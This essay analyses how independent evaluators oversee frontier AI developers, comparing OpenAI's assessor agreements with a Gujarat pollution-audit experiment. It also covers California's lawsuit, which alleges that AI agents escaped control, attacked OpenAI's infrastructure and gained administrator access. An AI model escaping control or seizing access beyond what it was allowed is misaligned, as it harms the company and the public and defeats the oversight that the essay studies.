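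By December, one of the agreements had run into problems. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". That narrow scope might leave Apollo unable to say whether the models can secretly act against users. If this account is right, Apollo's freedom to describe the limits on its work has already been useful, because the public learned of the problem before the final report.

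### What other developers have done

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, and Altman made his own commitment in response. METR has since assessed how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up the development of new models. It published its findings in November, and NPR reports that they increased concern that companies were getting close to using AI to build more powerful AI without people, and led to calls for regulation. An internal team might have reached the same conclusion, but it would have needed its employer's permission to publish.

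Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier exercise in February and March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one covering all four, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

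METR designed this exercise to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for a new product. This approach suits dangers that arise during research, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. It also lets METR compare developers, so a company with unusually weak monitoring can't easily claim that everyone does the same. But the companies took part voluntarily, and one that expected to compare badly could decline the next invitation.

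### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An outside assessor can lose her independence much as an internal safety unit can, because she may also want something from the company. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires factories with a high potential to pollute to get an environmental audit every year. The factories used to choose and pay their own auditors.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested another arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories to stay under the old system and changed the auditors' incentives at the rest.

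The researchers assigned auditors to those factories at random, so a factory could not pick a lenient one. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the readings, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they were not genuine.

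The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was above it. Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They became more truthful at the factories in the new system but not at the others, so they evidently knew how to take a proper reading, and better training would not have solved the problem.

The factories' average emissions also fell modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the largest reductions came from the worst polluters. These factories had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme cases.

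Because the researchers made several changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A simple calculation suggests why they might reinforce one another. Suppose an auditor expects $20,000 in future business from a client if she hides a problem, and would lose $200,000 in fees if a repeat test exposed her. If the chance of a repeat test is 5%, her expected loss is $10,000, which is less than she gains by lying. The chance would have to exceed 10% to deter her. If random assignment and central payment cut her gain from lying to $2,000, any chance above 1% would be enough.

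More inspections don't always help. In a related experiment by the same researchers in Gujarat, roughly doubling the number of government inspections at randomly chosen factories did little to reduce average emissions. The regulator had already been sending inspectors to many of the worst polluters, so the extra visits mostly went to factories that polluted less.

### How AI assessments compare

OpenAI's agreements lack most of what made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

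| Change in Gujarat | Arrangement at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the factory assigned the auditor. | OpenAI chose the four organisations and must approve Transluce's staff. |
| A central fund paid the auditor. | No central fund exists. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. |
| Other technicians repeated some of the readings. | OpenAI has announced no repeat assessments, and the four tasks hardly overlap. |
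| Accurate auditors earned more. | OpenAI has announced nothing similar. |
| The regulator received the results and could punish the factory. | OpenAI receives the results, and Transluce also sends its full report to the board's safety committee. |

Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict, but an assessor can still depend on the company for access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access to models and information on how test results affect releases, though they have not settled the details. OpenAI will probably have seen some of Transluce's findings before it decides how much access to give next time. Transluce may resist the resulting pressure, and its promise to publish refusals should help, but it still needs access to advanced models for its research.

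Goodfire has a different conflict. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is a good sign, but Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers debug their models, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. That work might make the models safer while adding little to independent oversight.

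Governments could copy the assignment and payment rules fairly easily. Illinois could collect a fee from each developer, pay the auditors itself and assign them from an approved list. Random assignment would work less well with only four or five qualified organisations, especially if some had to decline because they had recently worked for a competitor. A regulator could start by letting developers object to an auditor for a specific reason, such as a conflict of interest, but not choose the replacement.

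Repeat tests are harder to copy for AI models, because honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model's behaviour is deceptive, whereas two technicians measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. If a regulator punished every disagreement, assessors might all adopt the same cautious interpretation. The regulator would do better to start with facts that a second team can check, such as how many tests the company ran, how many it reported, and whether monitoring was running throughout.

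The regulator's power to punish also mattered in Gujarat. No assessor can fine OpenAI or stop a release, but the board's committee can stop one, so Transluce's direct route to the committee is more valuable than another public report would be. But the committee may hesitate to act on an ambiguous finding if a delay would be expensive.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state attorney general does not need a company's consent to investigate it. Rob Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face attack, filed on 16 November, is the strongest attempt so far to use that power against a leading AI developer. The court has not yet ruled on his allegations.

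Bonta makes two legal claims against OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company. He alleges unfair competition, partly because OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control when, he says, it did not. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a large number of people.

The California Attorney General's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it did not follow its internal policies. It also says OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. In the complaint, Bonta also cites more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of agents in its tests.

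OpenAI supplied that number, and the incidents were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. Some may have been small failures that ended inside the test environment. A company with good monitoring will record more incidents than one that rarely looks.

OpenAI denies being unusually careless. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI also complains that the suit singles it out, but this does not answer the allegation that it broke its own policies. It seems not to have filed a formal answer in court by early December.

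The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently, such as by the number of customers the company misled. An order might matter more to OpenAI's safety staff than the money, because a judge could require monitoring of every capable model, and a manager who wanted to save computing power could not waive that requirement.

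The suit could also uncover evidence that the embedded assessors can't see, such as internal messages. But lawsuits are slow, and this one began about four months after the attack.

Lawsuits can also make internal safety work harder. Bonta is using OpenAI's own count of incidents against it, and lawyers at other developers may respond by advising safety staff to write less down or asking them to send every worrying result to the legal department before anyone else sees it. Legislators could reduce the incentive to do this by setting lower penalties for companies that record incidents properly and report them promptly.
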